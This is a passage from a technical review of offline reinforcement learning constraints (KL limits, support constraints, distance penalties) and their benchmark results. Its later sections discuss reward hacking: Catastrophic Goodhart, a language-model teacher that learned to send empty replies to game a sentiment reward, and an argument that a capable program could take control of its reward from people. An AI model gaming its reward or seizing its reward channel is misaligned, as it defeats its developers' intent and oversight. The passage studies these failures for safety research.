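| GSBR | Squared distance beyond the radius | 95% | 99% | 85% |

GSBR's lead over RLT in success rate comes mostly from one OGBench task, where GSBR succeeded 95% of the time and RLT 58%. RLT's standard error on that task was 29 points, as it would be if one of three runs had failed completely. On the other 18 tasks, the two methods differ by about one point.

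GSBR has a clearer lead in throughput, the success rate divided by the average episode length. When each task is scaled so that the best method scores 1, GSBR averages 0.95 and RLT 0.77, a margin of 23%. GSBR had the highest throughput on ten tasks, but on none of the five LIBERO tasks. Xu and colleagues also tuned GSBR more for each task, choosing its penalty strength and quantile from up to 30 combinations, while RLT had one setting with at most nine values.

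The best evidence for local refinement comes from a task in OCBench, another benchmark, where choosing among the base policy's actions was enough to complete the task but not to complete it quickly. BFN and DSRL, which can only produce actions that the base policy might take, succeeded 97% and 96% of the time but only about 160 times an hour. GSBR, which can leave the base policy's support, succeeded 2,311 times an hour, and every other method that can do so succeeded at least 695 times an hour.

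A support constraint is less of a handicap in some settings. DSRL had the highest throughput on three LIBERO tasks, where the base policy is a large pretrained model. TD3+BC hardly improved on the base policy in LIBERO overall and did worse on three of the five tasks, as expected if it averages between modes.

On the same block-stacking tasks, setting GSBR's radius to zero lowered throughput by a third. The actor can still choose any sampled mode in that version, so the drop comes from pulling its actions towards individual samples.

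GSBR's penalty is finite, so a large enough overestimate can still draw the actor far outside the support. Such an overestimate is less dangerous than it would be offline, because the robot tries the overrated action and the poor result corrects the estimate, though this takes some practice time. GSBR also guards against overestimates by training ten Q-functions and subtracting half their standard deviation from their average in each target. Xu and colleagues have not yet tried it on physical robots, where a single bad action can break something.

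### Is distance a fair stand-in for reliability?

The main evidence in favour comes from Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*. They trained Q-functions on a one-dimensional walking task with differently shaped datasets. Errors tended to be low inside or near the *convex hull* of the data, the region that contains every weighted average of recorded points, and high far outside it. When they removed two small patches of AntMaze data on the route to the goal, three leading offline methods failed, although plenty of data remained on either side of the gaps.

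Li and colleagues support this with a bound for very wide two-layer networks. If an untried state-action pair is at distance D from the nearest recorded one, their estimated values differ by at most

C · (√(m · D) + 2D)

where m is the size of the smaller of the two input vectors and C is a constant. Mao and colleagues use the same result to justify ANQ. The bound is weak at short distances, where halving D lowers it by only about 30%. More importantly, it limits how much the network's estimates change, and the true values may change much faster. If a small extra movement drops the object or hits a wall, a smooth Q-function will overestimate that movement because it is close to a good one.

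The convex hull has a similar problem. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (1), the hull also contains 0, where the robot hits the obstacle. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DOGE, penalises the average distance to the actions recorded in a state. If half of them are at −1 and half at 1, that average is 1 for every action in between, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy out of the gap between them. GSBR and ANQ measure distance to individual examples, which avoids this error if their radius is smaller than the gap.

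Distance also depends on the units and on the task. A change of 0.1 may be harmless in one joint and cause failure in another, and Xu and colleagues gave each action dimension its own radius for LIBERO. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) call straight-line distance between state-action pairs "usually a bad choice" for estimating a model's errors. They instead learn a model of the environment and treat two pairs as close if the predicted next state changes little along a path between them. They report better results than with straight-line distance on tasks where the two measures differ. However, the learned distance depends on a model that may be wrong where data are scarce.

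Measures of distance to the nearest example don't account for how many examples there are. In the earlier state with 20 rare actions, each recorded five times, every rare action is at distance zero, including those that look good only because their five outcomes were lucky.

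## Which constraint biases the result least and earns the highest returns?

When action values are known, a support constraint with a low threshold biases the result least, because it excludes the fewest good actions. This has not clearly led to higher returns. Several support-constrained methods score well on D4RL, but a simple penalty on squared distance scores about as well. The same algorithm's total score can also differ more between two papers than the best methods differ from each other.

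### What each constraint gives up

In the earlier three-action state, β takes actions worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The best possible policy earns 2. A constraint's suboptimality bias is how far the best policy it allows falls short of 2.

| Constraint | Reward of the best policy | Suboptimality bias |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit of 0.5 nats | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Support constraint, threshold 0.01 | 2 | 0 |
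| Support constraint, threshold 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Density penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Density penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recorded actions only | 2 | 0 |

The setting matters as much as the type of constraint. Whatever the limit, the best policy under a KL limit earns at least β's reward of 0.35, and so does the best policy that may choose any recorded action. A density penalty can do worse than β if it is too heavy, and so can a support constraint if its threshold is too high.

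A method can have no suboptimality bias and still estimate values wrongly. IQL permits all three recorded actions, but with τ = 0.7 it values this state at 0.58. It would therefore rank a state where every action is worth 1 above this one, even though its own cloned policy would earn about 1.75 here. This value bias affects decisions when it differs between the options.

CQL has a more complicated value bias. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out where its repeated updates settle. If π takes only actions that β also takes, their result amounts to

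estimated Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) − α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1) − α · (discounted sum of D over later states)

where D is the chi-squared divergence between π and β. Suppose that in every state π always takes an action that β takes 5% of the time, so D is 19. With γ = 0.99, CQL undervalues the chosen action by 1,900α and every other supported action by 1,880α. The difference of 20α is the same pull towards β as in the maze of rooms and corridors. The much larger shared part has no effect on the choice within a state, but it makes routes on which π copies β look better than routes on which it departs from β.

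### Removing the bias inside the support

SVR (supported value regularisation), the method that Mao and colleagues propose, aims to lower the values of all unsupported actions and leave the others alone. It adds this penalty to the usual Bellman error:

α · [average over actions from u of (Q − Q_min)² − average over recorded actions of (u/β) · (Q − Q_min)²]

Q_min is the lowest value possible in the task, and u is any distribution that covers the whole action range. Weighting recorded actions by u/β gives them the weight they would have under u, but it cannot add actions that β never takes. The two averages therefore cancel for supported actions, leaving only the unsupported ones.

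For example, let β take three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and let u take each a third of the time. If f is the squared distance from Q_min, the first average is (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/3 and the second is (f₁ + f₂)/3. The difference is f₃/3, which pushes down only the value of the third action, the one β never takes.

Mao and colleagues prove that when the Q-function is a table and β is known exactly, these updates converge to the true value of π for every supported action and to Q_min for every other action. If errors push π outside the support, the values of supported actions can become too low but never too high. Alternating these updates with ordinary policy improvement leads to the best policy within β's support.

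The proof assumes exact Bellman targets, so an "unbiased" method can still be inaccurate on a finite dataset. In the earlier example of a state with 20 rare actions, each recorded five times, SVR would not correct the averages that are too high by chance.

The result also depends on the estimate of β. Write β̂ for that estimate. For a supported action, the minimum of SVR's loss is at

Q − Q_min = (target − Q_min) / (1 + (αu/β) · (1 − β/β̂))

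If β̂ is correct, the denominator is 1 and there is no bias. When αu equals β, an estimate 20% too low makes the gap between the action's value and Q_min a third too large, and an estimate of half the true density or less leaves the loss with no minimum, so the value can grow without limit. In the example with two clusters of actions, a Gaussian underestimated the density at both centres by a factor of about 8.

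Chae and colleagues similarly argue that SVR's Gaussian model of β makes the weights explode when the data have several clusters. Mao and colleagues point out that SVR needs β only at recorded actions, where it is easiest to estimate. When they replaced the Gaussian with a VAE, returns on D4RL locomotion improved only marginally, so the problem may be rare in those datasets.

The theorem was tested in a maze with a wall in the middle, where the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The data were 10,000 steps from a random policy, with no rightward moves in the 4-by-4 area around the start. Ordinary policy iteration badly overestimated the values and performed poorly. CQL did not overestimate them, but it failed to converge and also performed poorly. SVR found the best policy possible using only actions in the data, and its values closely matched the true ones.

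A second test mixed random and expert locomotion data in different proportions. SVR did better than CQL at nearly every proportion, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. CQL's returns dropped sharply when only 20% of the data came from an expert, while SVR often stayed close to expert level on Hopper and Walker2d. This pattern is expected, because CQL pulls the policy towards β's action proportions.

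### Comparisons that hold something fixed

SVR and CQL differ in more than how they treat supported actions, and most other pairs of methods also differ in more than their constraints. A few experiments come closer to isolating the constraint's effect.

In the matched-strength test described earlier, Wu and colleagues compared SPOT with plain cloning, BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC and PLAS, which chooses the random code fed to a VAE of β. BEAR was the worst at keeping the policy within the data, and did so only loosely even at its strongest settings. None of the five competitors uses a KL limit, so SPOT's lead isn't evidence that a density penalty beats a KL limit. The comparison with TD3+BC is the most informative, because both methods use the same base algorithm and the same scaling of Q-values.

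The comparison of STR with AWAC bears more directly on KL limits. The two methods differ mainly in STR's importance weights, which let it depart from β's proportions. Mao and colleagues varied λ for both methods and found that STR generally did better at every setting. The same λ doesn't keep both methods equally close to β, since STR can keep moving away over many updates. But if STR is ahead even at AWAC's best λ, a poor choice of λ for AWAC can't explain the gap. When the constraint became too loose, STR remained steadier than AWAC on the medium-replay data, though not on Hopper's medium data.

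The main contrary evidence comes from *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019), which introduced BRAC, a framework for using different penalties in one actor-critic algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested KL divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. They tuned every variant over six learning rates and five penalty strengths. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that none of the three had a consistent advantage in these tests.

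With unlimited samples, all three penalties are lowest when π equals β. BRAC therefore compared forms of distribution matching, and its result is weak evidence about support constraints. BEAR is a partial exception because it uses so few samples. But when Wu, Tucker and Nachum ran BEAR at its recommended limit, the penalty weight kept rising, which implies that the policy almost never met the limit. BEAR was in effect using a large penalty, and a fixed penalty did slightly better.

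The BRAC data also made the choice of divergence less important. Each dataset came from one half-trained policy with added noise, so none mixed a good policy with a bad one. *BRAC+* (2021) compares KL with MMD on six D4RL datasets, including such mixtures. KL was slightly better on two of the medium datasets and far better on the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where MMD did no better than cloning. The paper attributes this to MMD's low penalty on actions between the clusters of a mixture, as in the earlier example with a wide kernel. Kumar and colleagues had found MMD better than KL on medium-quality Hopper and Walker2d data, so which works better seems to depend on the data and the implementation.

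### What a distance penalty can achieve

TD3+BC is about as simple as an offline method can be. It adds one term to an online algorithm, so that the actor maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − c₁ · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and c₁ sets the strength. Researchers often count this as a pull towards β's whole distribution, but it only pulls towards β's mean action. Averaged over the actions recorded in a state, the squared distance equals (π(s) − mean)² plus the variance of those actions, and the policy can't change the variance. The penalty is the same, up to a constant, as −log β under a Gaussian that has equal width in every state. TD3+BC therefore belongs with the density penalties and, unlike a KL limit, does not reward the policy for spreading out its choices.

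Tarasov and colleagues kept this squared distance and added design choices that had become common since TD3+BC came out. ReBRAC, the resulting algorithm, has three hidden layers instead of two, normalises the activations inside the Q-networks, and uses larger batches on locomotion tasks. On AntMaze it raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999. It also subtracts a second distance penalty, with its own strength c₂, from the Bellman target:

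r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − c₂ · (a′ − â′)²]

where â′ is the action recorded in the next state. This deliberately biases the values. Here the variance does matter, because the penalty lowers the value of states where β's actions are widely scattered, whatever π does there.

ReBRAC still averaged 81.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, against 70.3 for a retuned TD3+BC and 72.9 for a retuned IQL. On AntMaze it averaged 76.8, against 28.7 for TD3+BC and 58.3 for IQL. These large gains came mostly from ordinary engineering, so when a new algorithm beats TD3+BC, it is hard to credit its new constraint. They also show that a method can earn high returns even when its value estimates are biased.

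### D4RL totals and their limits

The next table gives total scores on three sets of D4RL tasks. Only totals in the same column are comparable. A dash means that a method's main results don't include that set.

| Method | Constraint | 9 locomotion datasets | 15 locomotion datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | Implicit KL limit | 451 or 659 | 976 | 132 |
| IQL | Recorded actions only | 692 | 1,033 | 392 |
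| SPOT | Density penalty | 773 | – | 360 |
| STR | Support constraint | 789 | 1,162 | 430 |
| SVR | Low values outside the support | 823 | 1,201 | – |
| ReBRAC | Squared distance | 796 | 1,171 | 461 |

The nine datasets are medium, medium-replay and medium-expert, and the fifteen add random and expert data. The totals for SPOT, STR and ReBRAC on the nine datasets are within 23 points of each other, less than the standard deviation of SPOT's total (30). SVR is somewhat ahead on locomotion. SPOT beats IQL by 81 points on locomotion, but IQL beats SPOT on AntMaze.

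The SPOT paper gives AWAC a total of 451 on nine datasets, copied from the IQL paper, but the individual scores in the STR paper add up to 659 on the same datasets. On Walker2d's medium-replay data alone, AWAC scores 27 in one paper and 78 in the other. The 208-point difference in totals is larger than any gap between the other five methods in that column, so a weak implementation of a KL-limited method can make a support constraint look much better than it is.

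Tuning adds to the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing SPOT's λ in the simulator is impractical in real applications. On Hopper's medium data, single SPOT runs have a standard deviation of 8.7, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.8. If nine settings were equally good, the one with the highest average would look about 4 points better than it is. SPOT leads IQL by 20 points on that dataset, so luck in choosing λ explains only a small part of the lead. Simulator testing helps more by finding a suitable constraint strength.

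Tarasov and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by tuning on four training runs and reporting scores from ten new ones. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that extensive, undocumented tuning in the simulator has made methods hard to compare, and propose a protocol for counting how much tuning each method uses. They also combined many earlier designs in a single program, Unifloral, which lets researchers change one component at a time. They used it to build two new algorithms that did substantially better than established baselines.

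Constraints are also hard to compare because each type tends to come with its own way of training the policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) distinguishes weighted cloning, following the gradient of Q with a cloning penalty, and choosing the best of several samples from a model of β. KL limits usually come with weighted cloning, distance and density penalties with gradients, and approximate support constraints with sampling. Comparing AWAC with SPOT therefore changes both the constraint and the training method. The base algorithm can matter just as much, since SPOT failed on AntMaze when Wu and colleagues built it on SAC instead of TD3.

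As the ReDS results suggested, D4RL scores may also understate how much distribution matching lowers returns, because the behavior in the benchmark's locomotion data is about equally consistent across states.

### Flow and diffusion policies since 2025

Recent methods often replace the single Gaussian with a flow or diffusion model, but the same types of constraint remain.

- *KL limits.* *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) clones recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with Q. QAM trains a flow towards the same kind of reweighted distribution. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use diffusion models for both β and π, with a KL penalty between them.
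- *Distance penalties.* FQL penalises the squared distance between the actions that π and a flow model of β produce from the same random noise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, apply a cheaper flow-based penalty to both the policy and the Q-values. They place FQL, ReBRAC and their own method in the BRAC family.
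- *Support constraints.* DSRL, ReFORM and LASER train a policy to choose the noise that goes into a flow model of β. If the model is accurate, every choice produces an action within β's support.

The flow actor-critic of Chae and colleagues combines FQL's distance penalty with a penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions below a density threshold. In one experiment, they drew up to 50 actions from the trained policy at each step and took the one with the highest Q-value. FQL got much worse as the number of draws rose, so its distance penalty evidently still let the policy sample actions with overestimated Q-values. With the density-based penalty added, performance stayed steady. This is good evidence that the distance penalty alone was too weak, but the experiment added one constraint to the other rather than comparing them as alternatives.

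The method of Dong and colleagues shows that a KL-limited algorithm can introduce a value bias of its own. It adds η · (Q^β − Q) to each Bellman target, where Q^β is the value under β, in order to correct both overestimates and excessive pessimism. In a single state that repeats forever, the estimate settles at

[(1 − γ) · Q^π + η · Q^β] / (1 − γ + η)

With γ = 0.99, an η of only 0.01 puts the estimate halfway between the values of π and β. That helps if Q^π is badly overestimated, but it also halves the estimated size of any real improvement over β.

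In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) compared their method with other flow-based methods on 40 combinations of task and dataset from OGBench. LASER used the same settings throughout, while FQL, QAM and DSRL used settings tuned to the environment and dataset. LASER reached at least 95% of the best average success rate in 34 of the 40 cases. LASER and ReFORM had the highest average success rates on the noisier datasets, which the researchers attribute to the support constraint.

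The mathematics of LASER complicates that explanation. Its policy chooses a point z inside a ball, and the flow model turns z into an action. In training, the policy maximises its average Q-value plus α times the entropy of its choice of z. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy then chooses z with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Points spread evenly over the ball produce β's actions in β's proportions, so the actions that come out follow

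π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α)

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL limit. If the flow model is accurate, LASER's entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty. QAM is trained toward the same distribution, so LASER's lead over QAM must come from something other than the type of constraint, such as the penalty's strength or the training procedure.

One of LASER's ablations compares a KL penalty with a support constraint alone, inside the same algorithm. Removing the entropy bonus leaves only the support constraint, and everything else can stay the same. On a task with two cubes, the version without the bonus did worse than full LASER did across a fourfold range of α. In a simple navigation problem, it settled almost entirely on one action whose value was overestimated, and the agent got stuck against a wall.

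In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained the flow model from unevenly distributed points in the same ball and left the entropy bonus unchanged, which breaks the link with the KL formula. Success on the two-cube task was about the same. This suggests that closeness to β's proportions was not what helped, and that the benefit there may come from keeping the policy's choices spread out within the support.

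## Can a KL limit be too loose as well as too tight?

KL(π‖β) averages log ratios over π's actions, so an action that π rarely takes adds little to it, even if β takes that action far more rarely. Suppose β takes an action once in a million times and π takes it once in a hundred. The log ratio is 9.2, but it applies to only 1% of π's choices, so the divergence is just 0.08 nats. A limit of half a nat would let π take the action 5% of the time, 50,000 times as often as β does. The same limit stops a policy from choosing the best of ten common actions more than half the time, yet it gives little protection against a rare and harmful action.

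The table compares KL with three other measures. *Total variation distance* is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. D, which appears in CQL's penalty, is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/β − 1 over actions drawn from π.

| Change in an action's probability, from β to π | Total variation | KL (nats) | D | π/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 1.02 |
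| 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 2 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Never to 1% | 0.01 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Total variation distance is the same in every row, so it doesn't account for how rare an action is under β. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the expected reward become more likely than they were under β. If the reward is flawed and its maximum is harmful, all the added probability goes to harmful actions, even when β is perfectly trustworthy. They prefer KL for safety because any policy π with a finite KL(π‖β) gives zero probability to actions that are impossible under β.

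Experience can correct an overestimated value but not a flawed reward, because the program can try a rare action and receive exactly the high reward it predicted, even though its designers would have wanted something else.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much measured reward a policy can gain in this way. They treat measured reward as the sum of an output's true usefulness and an error. Their main result applies when measured reward under β is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policy then has an arbitrarily high average measured reward and a KL divergence from β arbitrarily close to zero.

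The proof uses a high reward threshold t and raises the share of outputs with rewards above t to c/t. Each of these outputs has a reward above t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward. The next table uses c = 1 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^−t.

| t | New share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | D, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
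|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average reward requires less and less KL divergence as t rises, while with the light tail it always requires about one nat. If true usefulness is light-tailed, it can hardly change when the divergence is close to zero, so the policy gets an enormous measured reward but is no more useful than β. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

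D grows in the heavy-tailed case, so a limit on D would block this construction. Any policy's average reward can exceed β's by at most √D times the standard deviation of the reward under β. For a given limit on D, this bound is finite whenever the standard deviation is finite, as it is for this tail.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises usefulness without limit. This can fail when error depends on usefulness. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of usefulness but occur only among mediocre outputs, so choosing outputs with a very high measured reward selects mediocre ones. They think errors in real reward models probably do depend on usefulness.

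To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models of the kind used to train chatbots. The rewards looked close to a bell curve in most tests, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. The best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are old and small by current standards.

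The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find one. Bounding the reward rules out the problem, but doing so by clipping can create a new flaw. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a huge loss as for a moderate one.

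### What an imitator cannot rule out

So far we have assumed that β is known exactly. Usually the learner has only an estimate β̂, trained to imitate β, and a policy can have a small divergence from β̂ but a large one from β. Suppose β never takes some action, β̂ takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches β's relative action frequencies, and π equals β̂. Then KL(β‖β̂), which imitation training tries to reduce, is only about 0.01, and KL(π‖β̂) is zero, but KL(π‖β) is infinite because π sometimes takes an action that β never takes.

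Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator will make this kind of error in any new situation. A *Bayesian* imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighting each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far. In an unfamiliar situation, many hypotheses that fit the past equally well make different predictions, so the imitator has to give some probability to each predicted action, including some that the demonstrator would never take. A program that seeks reward can then pick out those actions and take them often.

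Their theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L. The proof takes any hypothesis about the demonstrator and changes it so that the demonstrator behaves as before until some event E occurs, then follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If E has never happened, the data fit both hypotheses equally well.

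The change makes the program longer by Δ bits. The extra code describes the reward function, the event E and a short search for the plan. It also contains a number that combines the reward to aim for with the probability β̂ gave to the history so far. (Cohen and colleagues point out that one can adjust the target to make this number simple, perhaps at some cost in reward.) The changed hypotheses together therefore keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once E happens, β̂ gives the plan at least that much probability, and a policy that always follows the plan has

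KL(π‖β̂) ≤ Δ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats

for the rest of its life. The theorem as printed gives a slightly looser bound.

Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits. The bound is then 693 nats in total, which is only about 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. A limit on the total is much stricter than a limit on the average per action. But KL is an average over what π might do, so even a total limit of 10 nats would allow a policy that follows the plan with a probability of about 1.5% and otherwise behaves like β̂.

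The bound does not depend directly on how much the imitator has seen of the demonstrator. More data help only because simple events will already have happened, so the next unprecedented event takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

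The theorem assumes that the imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and that the agent also uses it to predict its surroundings. It shows that a policy with nearly the highest reward exists within the KL limit, but not that training would find it. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on a separate argument, that the surest way for a very capable program to secure its reward is to take control of the reward from people. For present systems, the more relevant claim is that imitators give too much probability to simple behaviour that their demonstrators would avoid.

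### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested that claim with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model wrote the teacher's lines. The agent's reward was how positive each student reply was, scored from 0 to 1 by a small classifier. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens. The researchers built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a set budget, because a fixed penalty per token had either stopped the agent from learning or become too weak once it found a high reward.

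With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then usually sent empty replies too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty replies used much of the teacher's budget, but after those Mixtral also predicted empty replies, so continuing them added very little KL. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the teacher fell silent less reliably, though it still used most of its budget on silence.

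The change made the conversations worse. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as the judge, rated the original model's transcripts better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total KL limit had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence.

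Always choosing a behaviour that has a probability of one in 22,000 adds 10 nats to the KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as their argument predicts, but this rests on a judgement about the training data that they could not check. The experiment also covers only one task, with six or seven training runs. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the step of the theory that connects simplicity to high reward remains untested. The experiment does clearly show that a policy's KL divergence can rise when it enters a simple pattern and then barely increase as it continues the pattern.

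### Underestimating β on purpose

Because overestimating β is the riskier error for a KL limit, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that deliberately underestimates it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda originally designed this imitator for imitation alone in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). At each step, it ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to that action.

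Suppose two hypotheses remain. The demonstrator goes left 90% of the time and right 10% under the first, and left 60% and right 40% under the second. The imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10% of the time, and asks the demonstrator to choose in the remaining 30%.

If the true hypothesis is among those that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than β does, so it gives zero probability to any action that β never takes. KL(π‖β̂) is then at least as large as KL(π‖β), so any limit on KL(π‖β̂) also holds for KL(π‖β). The true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times its starting weight.

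This guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start, and someone has to guess its weight in order to choose α. The imitator may also ask for help very often. If p is the probability of asking at a given step, the 2022 paper proves that the expected sum of p³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where w is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. The sum is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But with ten actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, which allows a 1% risk of losing the truth, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰. It says nothing about any realistic number of steps.

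A second theorem limits how likely an event can be under the imitator if it is very unlikely under the demonstrator. With the same figures, this limit is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below e^(−6,000,000), which are impossible in practice.

The imitator did much better than its bounds in a toy problem about a travel agency, where a demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy clients who leave if the recommendations look wrong. With about half a million hypotheses and 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or in about 4% of the cases where a client needed a restaurant. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the hypotheses included the true demonstrator, and the clients' needs never changed.

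Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses. But where a mistake could be catastrophic, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Using such an imitator also tightens the KL limit. Where the hypotheses disagree about everything, no policy has a finite divergence from the imitator, and the agent can only stop and ask.

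### Adding a penalty on large ratios

Another way to protect rare actions is to keep the ordinary estimate of β and change the penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study language models trained on a fixed set of human choices between pairs of responses. A reward model learned from those choices is least reliable for responses that the reference policy, which has the role of β, rarely produces. Their policy maximises

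average estimated reward − λ · [KL(π‖β) + D/2]

At the best policy, every response satisfies

π/β + log(π/β) = (estimated reward − Z)/λ

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL penalty alone gives only the log term, so the ratio π/β grows exponentially with the reward. With the extra term, a large ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about exp(R/λ) under the KL penalty but only about 1 + R/λ under the combined one.

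The table shows both penalties applied to two states. The first is the earlier ten-action state, where only one action earns any reward. In the second, a worthless action that β takes one time in a million has an estimated reward of 1, and every other action has an estimated reward of 0.

| λ | Best of ten, KL only | Best of ten, with D | Overrated action, KL only | Overrated action, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
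| 0.2 | 94% | 39% | 0.015% | 0.00045% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 72% | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.0018% |

At the same λ, the combined penalty makes the policy more cautious in both states. But λ can be much lower before the overrated action becomes common. At λ = 0.05, the policy nearly always takes the best of the ten actions and hardly ever takes the overrated one. A KL penalty doesn't do as well on both at any λ in the table.

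D is the right quantity to limit because it measures how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. The average error on π's outputs is at most √(1 + D) times the root-mean-square error on β's outputs. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates a one-in-a-million output by 100. Its root-mean-square error under β is 0.1. If π produces that output 1% of the time, its average error is 1, ten times as large. The bound is √101 × 0.1, also about 1. The KL divergence is only 0.08, which is small despite this increase in error.

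Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for χPO, their training algorithm. Pick any policy π* as a standard of comparison, and let C be the average of π*/β over π*'s outputs. With n recorded choices and a well-chosen λ, the shortfall relative to π* is at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and V limits the differences between the rewards that those policies imply. C depends only on π*, so the data need to cover one good policy. In the earlier analyses of KL-based training that Huang and colleagues cite, the guarantees get worse if the data fail to cover any policy the learner might choose.

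The guarantee assumes that the candidate policies include the best one under the combined penalty, and that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the difference in reward. The factor exp(2R) comes from that formula and is about 22,000 when R is 5. The best λ depends on C, which is unknown, and choosing λ without it gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C.

They illustrate the difference with four actions. Half the time, β takes a safe action worth 0.5, and most of the rest of the time it takes a worthless one. It takes each of the other two with probability 1/(2n), and one of these is worth 1 and the other nothing. A dataset of n examples may well contain neither rare action, so the learner may guess wrongly which is good. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05 a KL-penalised policy takes the wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the combined penalty.

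A better λ mostly fixes the KL penalty's problem in this example. At λ = 0.145, its policy takes the safe action 94% of the time, compared with over 99% for the combined penalty at λ = 0.05. So the example mainly shows that the KL penalty is more sensitive to the choice of λ than the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate example where they prove that no λ works for DPO, a widely used method that trains on human choices with an implicit KL penalty.

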